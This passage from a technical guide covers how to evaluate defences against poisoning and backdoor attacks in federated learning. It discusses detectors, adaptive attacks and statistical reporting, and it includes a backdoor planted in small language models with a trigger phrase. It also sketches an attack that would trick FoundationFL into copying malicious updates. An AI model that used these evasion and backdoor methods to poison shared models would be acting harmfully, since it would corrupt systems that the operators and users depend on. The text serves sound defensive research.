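| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who ran only the single attack would choose the trimmed mean over Krum, but running only the repeated attack would reverse that choice. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, which causes Krum to fail. The updates in the repeated attack are subtle enough to pass the trimmed mean, which did worse than plain averaging against that attack.

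An attack's success can also depend on when the server selects the malicious clients. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on only a fragment of the trigger, such as one corner of a patch, and the fragments together activate the backdoor. The original paper reported that this worked better than giving every malicious client the whole trigger, but it assumed that the server selects all the attackers in the same rounds. With random selection, Dao and colleagues found that the whole trigger worked better. On CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, the distributed attack succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

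### The same detection rate with very different damage

BackFed also includes detectors, and its results show that a detection rate measured against one attack is a poor guide to the rate against another. Dao and colleagues adapted Multi-Krum into a detector by giving it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against five backdoor attacks. In the edge-case attack, the triggers are inputs that honest clients seldom hold. In A3FL and IBA, the attacker keeps adjusting the trigger to suit the current shared model.

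| Attack | Malicious updates caught | Attack success with the detector | Attack success with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger | 83.7% | 3.4% | 37.8% |
| Fixed trigger | 83.0% | 12.2% | 58.2% |
| Edge-case | 83.5% | 35.4% | 46.6% |
| A3FL | 84.5% | 60.5% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate stayed within three points while attack success ranged from 3.4% to 100%. (The text of *BackFed* describes near-random detection of A3FL and IBA by every method, which its own figures for Multi-Krum contradict.)

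However, some of IBA's measured success did not come from poisoning. Its triggers worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, because an optimised trigger can also make a clean model misclassify images. No filter on updates could have prevented those errors. Subtracting the triggers' success rate on the clean model leaves roughly 40 points or more attributable to poisoning.

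Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, caught 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, and the attack still succeeded every time. That detection rate is less impressive than it looks because only 13.5% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the updates would be malicious on average, so flagging every client would have been about as precise.

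The detectors' ranking also changed with the dataset. Against the fixed trigger, Multi-Krum's detection rate fell from 83.0% on CIFAR-10 to 26.3% on FEMNIST. The rate for DeepSight, which inspects the clients' models and groups them by similarity, rose from 10.4% to 93.7%. Anyone who tested on only one of these datasets would have picked the wrong detector for the other.

Clean accuracy can expose a defence that stops attacks by stopping the model from learning. The robust learning rate method reverses the server's step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. It held the A3FL attack's success rate on FEMNIST to 0.2%, compared with 60.1% under plain averaging. But when Dao and colleagues used it to train a model from scratch without attackers, accuracy was only 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

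### What overall accuracy hides

Khan and colleagues cut nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a tenth of their size, leaving one class dominant, as might happen in a real dataset. They then trained with the trimmed mean and ran the Stat-Opt attack.

| Measure | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Accuracy on the large class | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Average accuracy over all ten classes | 52% | 27% |

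Based on the last two rows, accuracy on the nine small classes averaged about 48% without the attack and 23% under it. Overall accuracy under attack was higher than with balanced classes, where it fell to 42.7%, because the large class lost less accuracy and counted for more of the overall figure. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the imbalance had made the model more robust.

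Accuracy for individual clients can also be lower than the overall figure. Khan and colleagues' attack on FEMNIST left overall accuracy at 66%, but most clients had lower accuracy than that on their own data. An operator who promises clients a useful model should report the accuracy of the worst-served clients as well as the average.

### Errors in attack code

A benchmark is only as reliable as the attacks in it. Dao and colleagues reviewed published attack code and found several errors:

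- Most attacks added the trigger after the program had normalised the image. In real use the attacker can change only the original image, so the trigger has to come first.
- A3FL's official code let poisoned inputs take values from −2 to 2, although valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much weaker when they corrected this.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, contained a faulty copy of DeepSight, which made that defence much worse at finding malicious updates.
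- The Neurotoxin attack used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

According to the conference version of *BackFed*, such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. Any defence tested with the same code would look worse than it is, unless it stopped the inflated version too.

Evaluators can catch some of these errors with little effort. They can save a few triggered images as ordinary files, reload them and check that the backdoor still works. Before testing a defence, they can confirm that their copy reproduces the results in the original paper.

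Speed also matters, because slow tests discourage people from trying more attacks. Dao and colleagues report that, with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, BackFed ran more than seven times faster than FLPoison, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that covers both backdoors and data poisoning.

### Little evidence on language models

Khan and colleagues found that the defence papers they surveyed relied on image classification. Tests on language are rarer and mostly use small models. For BackFed, Dao and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact language model, to classify tweets as positive or negative, and trained a word-prediction model on Reddit comments. They kept all their models under 20 million parameters.

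In the Reddit test, the backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with the attackers' chosen word, "delicious". The attackers controlled 10% of clients and scaled up those clients' updates. The attack success rate was above 95% for both language models and stayed there for 200 rounds after the attack stopped. These runs show that such models are vulnerable but don't compare defences.

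There is even less evidence on federated fine-tuning of large language models. Clients often send changes to a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and it is unclear whether a filter tuned on image classifiers would work on these updates. An operator who plans to fine-tune a large language model this way needs to test the filter with their own model, fine-tuning method and kind of text, rather than rely on a detection rate from CIFAR-10.

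### The case that tests assume too many attackers

Some researchers think most tests exaggerate the danger. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that nobody could compromise the share of clients that attack papers assume. Khan and colleagues give a similar example from StackOverflow, a dataset of posts by about 300,000 users of a programming website, with each user treated as a client. To control the usual 20% of clients, an attacker would have to break into 60,000 devices.

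Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, add several objections about how attackers behave:

- Random selection keeps malicious clients out of most rounds, and they can't choose when to take part.
- An attacker who needs to see the honest updates has to wait for slow clients to finish, and may then miss the server's deadline.
- Scaling up malicious updates often damages the model's ordinary accuracy so badly that the operator would notice.

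*BackFed* reports that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a server could block them with a time limit.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under what they consider practical conditions. Between 1% and 10% of 100 clients were malicious, the server selected ten at random, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. The researchers averaged attack success over the last tenth of training, because the final round alone could catch a brief peak.

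Several attacks succeeded on almost every dataset under idealised conditions, but the results depended much more on the dataset when conditions were practical. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, the edge-case attack still worked, but three others had much lower success. On Purchase, the distributed attack did well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Several attacks remained highly successful on film reviews and news articles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but more selective than the literature implies.

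Khan and colleagues found an even larger effect of scale. On StackOverflow, with 50 clients per round and no robust rule, Stat-Opt did serious damage with 20% malicious clients and none with less than 5%, though the paper elsewhere gives the threshold as 2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found some damage on other datasets with 0.01% malicious clients.

### How far the case holds

The cost of breaking into devices is a persuasive reason to assume that an attacker controls only a small share of a large population of phones, but it matters less if the attacker can enrol fake clients, as in PoisonedFL. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends on how the server admits clients.

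The StackOverflow result is weaker evidence than it seems. Stat-Opt produces modest updates meant to pass robust rules, but a plain average has no filter, so an attacker could send a far larger update. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, it will select at least one attacker in about 40% of rounds, or roughly 600 of the experiment's 1,500. The server's Adam optimiser limits how far one extreme update can move the model, but Khan and colleagues did not test an attack with larger updates, even though they recommend tailoring attacks to the defence.

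Random selection also protects less than Chen and colleagues suggest. They calculate that if the server selects 10% of clients each round, an attack has only a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds. That is the chance of selecting one particular client five times in a row. With ten malicious clients among 100, the server selects at least one of them in about 67% of rounds, so the chance that it does so in all five given rounds is about 13%.

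They also calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four among the ten selected. But an attacker doesn't need that certainty in every round. With 20 malicious clients, the server would select four or more of them in about 11% of rounds, or around 55 times in 500 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested no defences and left out their incomplete results for untargeted attacks. They also changed several conditions at once, so the effect of each is unclear. Their practical setting used an $\alpha$ of 0.9, which makes clients' data more alike than either Dirichlet setting in the Fashion-MNIST test. Attackers might have done better with data as uneven as in that test's hardest setting.

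### One hospital can be 20% of a federation

The objection to large attacker shares mostly does not apply to small federations of institutions. If five hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 20% of the clients. The attacker has to break into one organisation instead of 60,000 devices, and that organisation takes part in every round.

| Institutions | Share if one is malicious | Share if two are malicious |
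|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |

An attacker who breaks into one of five hospitals controls 20% of the members, so a test can't realistically simulate a smaller share. Such an attack may be less likely than one on phones, because institutions may have better security and the other members know who they are. But a lower chance of a break-in doesn't shrink the share an attacker controls afterward, so the test's settings should include only the number of malicious members.

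The evaluator also needs to know what information the server can access. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, note that secure multi-party computation hides each client's update from the server by design. A filter that inspects individual updates can't run on such a system without changes, however well it performs in a simulation. Robust rules are also uncommon in practice. Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 federated learning platforms and list protection against poisoning for only three.

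### Testing a realistic attacker and a worst-case attacker

An operator can avoid much of this dispute by testing both a realistic attacker and a worst-case attacker, and labelling the results clearly. The realistic attacker represents what the defence is likely to face, and the worst-case attacker shows how much room there is for error in that estimate. The settings below are examples for a service with a million phones and for a federation of ten hospitals.

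| Setting | Phones, realistic | Phones, worst case | Hospitals, realistic | Hospitals, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 0.01% (100 phones) | 10% (100,000 phones) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Takes part | When selected | When selected | Every round | Every round |
| Knows the aggregation rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows thresholds and honest updates | No | Yes | No | Yes |

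Krum allows at most three attackers among ten clients. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a practical share of attackers for model poisoning, while Chen and colleagues use up to 10%. These shares differ by a factor of 1,000, so an operator has to justify the choice from their own enrolment checks instead of citing a standard figure.

Both attackers should use the strongest attack that their knowledge allows. If the realistic attacker used only a simple attack such as label flipping, the test would mix up the number of clients an attacker can control with the attacker's skill. Software for advanced attacks is public, so even an attacker with few clients may be able to use it.

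When attackers control a very small share of clients, a short test may include too few malicious updates to evaluate the defence. If 100 of a million phones are malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round, it selects a malicious phone in only about 1% of rounds. A test of 200 rounds would contain about two malicious updates on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. A detection rate based on so few updates would be meaningless, and an undamaged model would be little evidence that the defence works. The evaluator can run the test for the thousands of rounds that real training takes, or repeat it many times.

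Testing several shares of attackers between the two extremes also shows roughly where the defence starts to fail. Chen and colleagues found that attack success sometimes fell as the number of attackers rose, so a defence that works at 1% and 10% could still fail at 5%.

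## Reporting the result and judging the claim

Most of the rules for testing a defence against attackers who adapt come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Unlike poisoning, these attacks happen after training, but in both cases a claim of robustness covers every attack of a certain kind, while a test can try only a few.

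In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out rules for these tests when researchers were quickly breaking most published defences. They advise anyone who builds a defence to try as hard as possible to show that it fails. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against other defences.

Adaptive tests soon became normal, but many of them were poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary model. A common fault in the original tests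 was reusing an attack built to beat an earlier defence.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Recent examples in poisoning research include Khan and colleagues' attack on FLDetector, a defence that had passed its developers' adaptive test.

### The test, step by step

1. State the claim and the threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The claim should include the largest acceptable loss, so that an experiment can contradict it. The abstract of *FLAegis* promises "consistently high performance even under strong adversarial conditions", which is too vague to test on its own. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may keep a small secret, but only if it is easy to replace and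 attackers can't extract it. A fixed threshold fails the second condition if the server tells clients whether it accepted their updates.

2. Confirm that each attack harms an undefended model. This model should differ from the defended one only in the defence itself, because other changes made at the same time, such as a lower learning rate, may stop the attack by accident.

3. Run the defence with no attack, and record both its false positives and the model's accuracy. Repeating this at several thresholds shows what a stricter filter would cost. The evaluator should choose the threshold now, on separate data, and keep it for the remaining steps.

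4. Run a few fixed attacks that differ in kind. Three attacks that all shift the honest mean in nearly the same way add little to one. A defence that fails here needs no further testing, but passing is only a minimum.

5. Design an attack for this particular defence, and tune it until more effort stops increasing the damage.

6. Vary the attackers' share and the strength of their updates until the defence fails. If a filter that only compares clients' updates with each other still seems to work when 60% of clients are malicious and coordinated, the attack code probably contains an error.

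7. Report detection and residual damage side by side for every attack, together with the attack's settings.

8. Give the defence to someone else to break. Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They also recall that an earlier re-evaluation spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them, so developers should release working code and trained models. For federated learning, they should add the random seeds, the division of the data and the list of malicious clients.

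Outside testers also have to stay within the claim's threat model. A successful attack with 40% malicious clients does not refute a claim of protection against 20%, although an operator would want to know about it.

Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their checklist, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail to satisfy some.

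### When the adaptive attack fails

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, shows how easily an evaluator can mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. It keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to an input make the output jump. Most attacks search for a harmful input by following the gradient, and the jumps make the gradient useless, so the search fails even though harmful inputs still exist.

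A poisoning filter that only accepts or rejects updates gives a gradient-based search little information. An evaluator should therefore also try a search that needs only the filter's decisions, like the one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use to find the largest shift that a rule accepts.

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues found several tests in which the attack would have failed for this reason even with a perfect search. Poisoning attacks that maximise the distance from the honest mean can fail in the same way. The evaluator can check for this by training a few models and seeing whether accuracy falls as the distance grows.

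The attacks that broke the thirteen defences were simpler than the adaptive tests in the original papers. Complicated defences often depended on one or two of their parts, so it helps to switch parts off one at a time and concentrate on those that matter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdapt, by Krauß and colleagues, automates the choice of weights, but a person still has to work out what the filter measures and what harm to aim for.

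Four checks, adapted from Carlini and colleagues' advice, help to expose a weak attack:

- The attack should succeed against a deliberately weakened version of the defence, such as one with a much looser threshold.
- It should do at least as much damage as every fixed attack.
- Doubling the number of search steps or tuning trials should make almost no difference.
- Giving the attacker more clients should never reduce the damage, because the extra clients could simply behave honestly.

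Chen and colleagues sometimes found that attack success fell as the number of attackers rose. Such a fall is probably due to poor tuning or chance, so the evaluator should not credit it to a defence.

### Why the headline is the worst result

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a defence's average result over several attacks can overstate the protection it gives. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* compares defences including FLAME, which removes outlying updates and adds noise to the rest, and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the clients' models. Over the six attacks in its main comparison, CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.75 accuracy with FLAME and 0.76 with FreqFed. Their lowest accuracies were further apart, at 0.59 with FLAME and 0.69 with FreqFed.

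The evaluator should find the worst attack separately for each setting. Suppose attack A lowers accuracy by 30 points on one dataset and has no effect on another, and attack B does the reverse. Each attack lowers accuracy by 15 points on average, but an attacker who knows which dataset the operator uses can choose the one that lowers it by 30. Carlini and colleagues go further and take the worst attack for each input. That suits adversarial examples, which an attacker can craft one at a time. A poisoning attacker has to commit to an attack before training ends, so taking the worst attack for each setting is the closer equivalent for poisoning.

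Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the damage. If ten attacks are equally harmful and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the worst will look about 1.5 points more harmful than it is. Repeating the worst attack with new random seeds removes this bias.

### Seeds, split outcomes and zero failures

The result of a training run depends partly on random choices, such as the model's starting parameters, the division of the data and which clients are malicious. One run per attack therefore cannot show whether a difference of two points is due to chance. The evaluator should repeat each test with several seeds and use the same seeds for the defended and undefended models, so that neither benefits from a luckier division of the data.

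For accuracy, the mean and a 95% interval are usually enough. With $n$ runs and a standard deviation of $s$, the interval is

$$\text{mean} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.26 for ten runs and 2.78 for five.

An average success rate misleads when runs split into successes and failures, as backdoor tests often do. If a backdoor works every time in four runs and never in the other six, its average success rate is 40%, which no single run produced. An operator trains one model, which will either have a working backdoor or not. The report should list all ten results and state that the backdoor worked in 4 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

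Even a perfect record leaves room for failure. If a defence fails in none of $n$ independent runs, the highest failure rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence passes all 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 14%. A defence that fails in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. To bring the limit below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 runs without a failure. The runs have to be independent, so 1,500 rounds of one training run do not count as 1,500 tests.

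The limit also applies only to the attack tested. Running that attack more times doesn't show how well the defense would handle a better one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

### Reading a published table

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes a defence called SafeFL and reports both detection and the accuracy of the finished models, so readers can compare the two. The server stores the first 25 or 30 shared models, then constructs 100 artificial training examples that would move a model along roughly the same path. It measures the loss of each client's model on these examples, assuming that malicious models will do worse. The SafeFL-CL version groups the clients by loss and averages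 only the models from the largest group.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for the paper's adaptive attack when 30 of 100 clients are malicious. FedREDefense flags client models that the server can't reconstruct well from a small set of artificial data. The share of missed clients is correct only if the paper swapped its two error columns, as its detection accuracies imply.

| Defence | Detection accuracy | Malicious clients missed | Model accuracy, no attack | Model accuracy, adaptive attack |
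|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 0.85 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| FedREDefense | 0.85 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| FreqFed | 0.82 | 27% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SafeFL-CL | 0.95 | 3% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

FLDetector and FedREDefense had the same detection accuracy, but the models they protected differed by 13 points. The share of missed attackers is not enough to explain this difference. FLDetector missed twice as many as FedREDefense, but FreqFed missed more than either and its model lost nothing. SafeFL-CL missed a ninth as many attackers as FreqFed, but its model ended only one point ahead.

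Backdoors show the same pattern. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, FLDetector and DeepSight both detected the distributed backdoor attack with an accuracy of 0.87, and their error rates were within a percentage point of each other. But the backdoor worked on 45% of triggered images with FLDetector and 9% with DeepSight.

Plain averaging without an attack reached an accuracy of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, five points higher than SafeFL-CL under the adaptive attack. The paper does not give the accuracy of plain averaging under attack, so the benefit of each defence is unknown. The results for two other defences are a partial substitute. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 0.21 with the coordinate-wise median and 0.14 with the trimmed mean, so the attack clearly harmed some models.

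The tables give single figures without uncertainty intervals, and one comparison suggests that chance affects the results. FLAME's model reached 0.72 with no attackers and 0.77 when 30% of clients ran an attack designed against the trimmed mean. The attack is unlikely to have improved the model. If ordinary variation can produce a five-point gap, a one-point lead over FreqFed is weak evidence that SafeFL-CL is better.

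The paper gives its adaptive attacker full knowledge of the clients' models and the server's defence. It says the attack follows Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 method, but doesn't explain how the researchers changed that method to get past SafeFL's artificial examples. This may be the kind of reuse that Tramèr and colleagues warn about. The adaptive attack is also untargeted. The paper tests several backdoor attacks, but describes none that tries to keep a low loss on the artificial examples. Attackers receive the same early models that the server stores, so they could construct similar examples and train a backdoored update that does well on them. They could also interfere in the first rounds, when the server relies only on a simple clustering step to keep malicious updates out of the stored models.

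The results for other shares of attackers include only detection accuracy. With 10% malicious clients, SafeFL-CL scored 0.93 under the adaptive attack, while a detector that flagged nobody would score 0.90. That means seven errors among 100 clients. The defence could have caught anywhere from three of the ten attackers, if all seven errors were missed attackers, to all ten, if all seven were honest clients flagged by mistake.

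The results support the claim that SafeFL-CL limited the damage from one strong, general attack on accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious. They do not show that it would withstand an attacker who targets its artificial examples.

### An invented evaluation, from raw numbers to verdict

This example uses a hypothetical defence and invented numbers. The developers advertise a 98% detection rate. They also claim that when up to 20% of clients are malicious and know how the filter works, an image classifier trained with the defence is at most five percentage points less accurate than a clean, undefended model.

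The evaluators run each attack with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, for 200 rounds on each of ten seeds, which gives 40,000 malicious updates per attack. The filter flags all of them under sign flipping and large random noise, and 37,600 under label flipping. In total it flags 117,600 of 120,000, or 98%, so the advertised rate is correct. With no attack, the filter flags 6,000 of 200,000 honest updates, or 3%.

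Next, the evaluators design an adaptive attack. Their first version lowers the defended model's accuracy only to 84.1%. After they try other directions and adjust the size of the shift, accuracy falls to 76.2%. In a test run, doubling the number of tuning trials lowers it by another 0.2 points, so they stop. They then give the code to a second team, which finds a better attack in two weeks.

| Attack, 20% malicious | Malicious updates flagged | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, defended | Points lost |
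|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.0% | 89.2% | 0.8 |
| Sign flipping | 100% | 41.0% | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| Large random noise | 100% | 12.0% | 89.1% | 0.9 |
| Label flipping | 94% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 1.6 |
| Adaptive, first team | 3% | 58.0% | 76.2% | 13.8 |
| Adaptive, second team | 1% | 55.0% | 71.0% | 19.0 |

The last column compares the defended model with the clean undefended model, which scores 90.0%. Label flipping hardly harms the undefended model, so withstanding it is weak evidence that the defense works. The average loss over the five attacks is 7.3 points, but the main result is the loss of 19.0 points.

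The evaluators repeat the second team's attack with fewer malicious clients. When 10% of clients are malicious, the mean loss is 4.5 points. The standard deviation over ten seeds is 1.4 points, which gives an interval of 3.5 to 5.5, so the evaluators cannot rule out a loss above the promised limit of five points. At 5%, the mean loss is 2.0 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.6.

Another test uses a backdoor trained to pass the filter, with 20% malicious clients. The backdoor works on at least 96% of triggered images in seven of the ten runs and on at most 2% in the other three. Accuracy on ordinary images stays at 88.9%, so the developers would not have noticed the backdoor.

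The claim is false because the defence lost 19 points of accuracy at a share of attackers for which the developers promised a loss of at most five. It still did better than plain averaging under every attack on accuracy tested, and by 16 points under the worst one. The evidence would support the narrower claim that, with 5% malicious clients, this model on this dataset lost about two points to the strongest attack on accuracy that two teams could find. The developers should make no claim about backdoors. They can keep quoting the 98% if they name the three attacks used to measure it.

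### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High detection rate on fixed attacks | The filter recognises those attacks | How much damage the missed updates do, and what other attacks would do |
| Few false positives with no attack | The filter seldom excludes honest clients with similar data | Whether it stops anyone |
| Small residual damage from fixed attacks that ruin an undefended model | The defence protects against attackers who do not adapt | Attackers who know the defence |
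| Small residual damage from a tuned adaptive attack | The defence withstands the best attack found, at the shares tested | Better attacks, other data and larger shares |
| Failed attempts by outside teams with full access | The developers' own result was probably not due to a weak attack | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| No failures in $n$ independent runs | The failure rate under that attack is below about $3/n$ | The failure rate under any other attack |
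| A proof whose assumptions hold in the real system | A limit that covers every attack | Any quantity the proof does not bound, such as accuracy |
| One successful attack within the threat model | The claim is false as stated | Whether the technique could work in a better form |

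## Combining detection with other protection

An operator can keep a filter that fails an adaptive test and add protection that does not depend on catching every attacker, such as limiting the effect of malicious updates the filter misses, having several models vote, or repairing the model after an attack. The operator also needs to test each addition against attackers who adapt to it.

### Adding copies of one client's update

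Norm clipping and robust aggregation rules already limit each client's influence. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that operators can strengthen the existing rules instead of inventing new ones. Its method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates to the real ones and then applies the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median to them all. This is meant to reduce the spread among updates, because a wide spread makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones.

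In each round, the server finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter. These values form two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$. Each client's score is the distance from its update to the nearer extreme:

$$s_i = \min\big(\lVert g_i - g_{\max} \rVert,\; \lVert g_i - g_{\min} \rVert\big)$$

The server adds copies of the highest-scoring update, by default one for every two clients. With 100 clients, the robust rule receives 150 updates, 51 of which are identical.

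The table gives error rates on test data with 20% malicious clients. The attack columns show the error rate under the worst of six untargeted attacks, including Stat-Opt, Min-Max and Min-Sum. HAR is a dataset of phone sensor readings, and CelebA is a set of face photographs.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | FoundationFL with trimmed mean, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
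| MNIST | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18% | 47% | 20% |
| HAR | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Purchase | 17% | 47% | 22% |
| CelebA | 23% | 56% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 79% | 25% |

The remaining damage never exceeded five points. FoundationFL with the trimmed mean matched plain averaging on all six datasets when there was no attack. It cut the success rate of a scaled backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 2%.

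The choice of synthetic updates matters. When Fang and colleagues instead drew them at random around the clients' average, the trimmed mean's error on MNIST under Stat-Opt rose from 27% to 91%.

There is much less evidence that FoundationFL protects against adaptive attackers. The paper lists two adaptive attacks, and FoundationFL kept the error at 6% under both. But both come from *A Little Is Enough*, published six years earlier, and neither is designed to influence which update the server copies. The tests also omit Dyn-Opt, which did far more damage to the trimmed mean than Stat-Opt in earlier work.

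An attacker may be able to exploit the copying. Suppose eight honest clients send (1, 1) and two malicious ones send (100, −100) and (−100, 100). The extremes are then (100, 100) and (−100, −100). Each malicious update is 200 away from both extremes, while the honest updates are 140 away from the nearer one, so the server makes five copies of a malicious update.

If it copies (100, −100), the trimmed mean receives six values of 100, eight of 1 and one of −100 for the first parameter. Dropping the two highest and two lowest values leaves an average of 37. Without the copies, the trimmed mean would have been 1. The attacker can raise the average as high as they like by sending larger numbers.

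The median would still output 1 here. But once more than a quarter of clients are malicious, the malicious updates and the copies together outnumber the honest updates, so the median fails too.

Nobody appears to have tested this attack, and the researchers' code may differ from the published algorithm. The paper also states that a higher score means an update is more likely to be malicious, which contradicts copying the highest-scoring update. The convergence proof assumes that the server generates the synthetic updates from a clean dataset, so it does not rule out the attack. Before relying on the method, an operator should test whether it can be made to copy a malicious update.

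### Splitting clients into groups that vote

Voting can guarantee that a model's answer stays the same, whereas robust aggregation theory only bounds parameters and gradients. In centralised training, Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote.

In federated learning, one malicious client can poison any number of its own examples, so a limit on poisoned examples is of little use. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits clients, rather than examples, into groups. In FLCert-D, one version of the method, the server assigns each client to one group by hashing its user ID, which the client can't change after registration. Each group trains its own shared model, using any aggregation rule, and the models vote on every input.

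Suppose $n_y$ models vote for the winning label and $n_z$ for the runner-up. The answer is certain to survive up to

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because a malicious client can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

For example, suppose 20 models classify a picture, with 14 votes for "cat", five for "dog" and one for "bird". Then $m^*$ is 4. Four malicious clients in four different "cat" groups could switch four votes to "dog", but "cat" would still win 10 to 9. A fifth malicious client in another "cat" group could make "dog" win 10 to 9.

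The formula uses the votes of models trained without attackers, but an operator sees only votes that attackers may already have changed. The operator can still apply the same arithmetic to the observed votes. If they are 14 to 5, replacing up to four malicious clients with honest ones would not have changed the answer.

The guarantee covers every attack, including backdoors. If the number of malicious clients is no greater than the certified limit $m^*$ for a triggered image, the image gets the same label as it would have without them. Cao and colleagues prove that no higher limit can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the groups train. The calculation assumes that one malicious client completely controls its group's vote, so a robust rule inside the groups doesn't raise $m^*$, though it may help in practice.

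Certified protection can reduce accuracy. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups and similar data on every client, Cao and colleagues certified 81% accuracy against 100 malicious clients. For 81% of test images, the answer was correct and no attack by 100 clients could have changed it. Accuracy under any particular attack could be higher, but ordinary federated models reach 95% or more on this easy dataset.

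The groups' models are weak because they learn from little data. Each group has two clients on average, who together hold about 120 images. Larger groups would train better models, but there would be fewer groups, and $m^*$ can never exceed half their number.

In a small federation, this trade-off can remove the reason for training together. Certifying an answer against three malicious hospitals out of ten requires it to win by at least six votes, so there must be at least six groups. Most hospitals would then train alone or with one other. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment, models trained at a single site did much worse than the shared model.

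Voting is also difficult to use with large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To certify an answer against that many, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes. The developer would therefore have to train at least 500 models, each on an average of at most 0.2% of the data.

Clients don't need to do more computation than in ordinary federated learning, because each one helps train only its own group's model. The server, however, must store every model and run all of them for each prediction. With 500 groups, each prediction requires 500 model runs, which would be impractical on a phone.

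A second version, FLCert-P, draws groups at random and lets them overlap. With 100 clients and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, so the server trains models for only a sample of them. It estimates the vote shares from that sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The operator sets that chance in advance.

An operator who combines voting with a detector should run the detector separately inside each group. If the detector compares clients across groups, a malicious client could cause the server to remove honest clients from other groups. The malicious client would then affect several votes, and the certificate would no longer hold.

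### Tracing attackers after deployment

People may discover a backdoor only when they notice a strange mistake in the deployed model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which starts from that mistake and traces it to the clients that caused it. FLForensics can find clients that FLDetector misses by design. FLDetector checks only whether a client's updates are consistent with the training rules, and a client that trains correctly on poisoned data meets that test.

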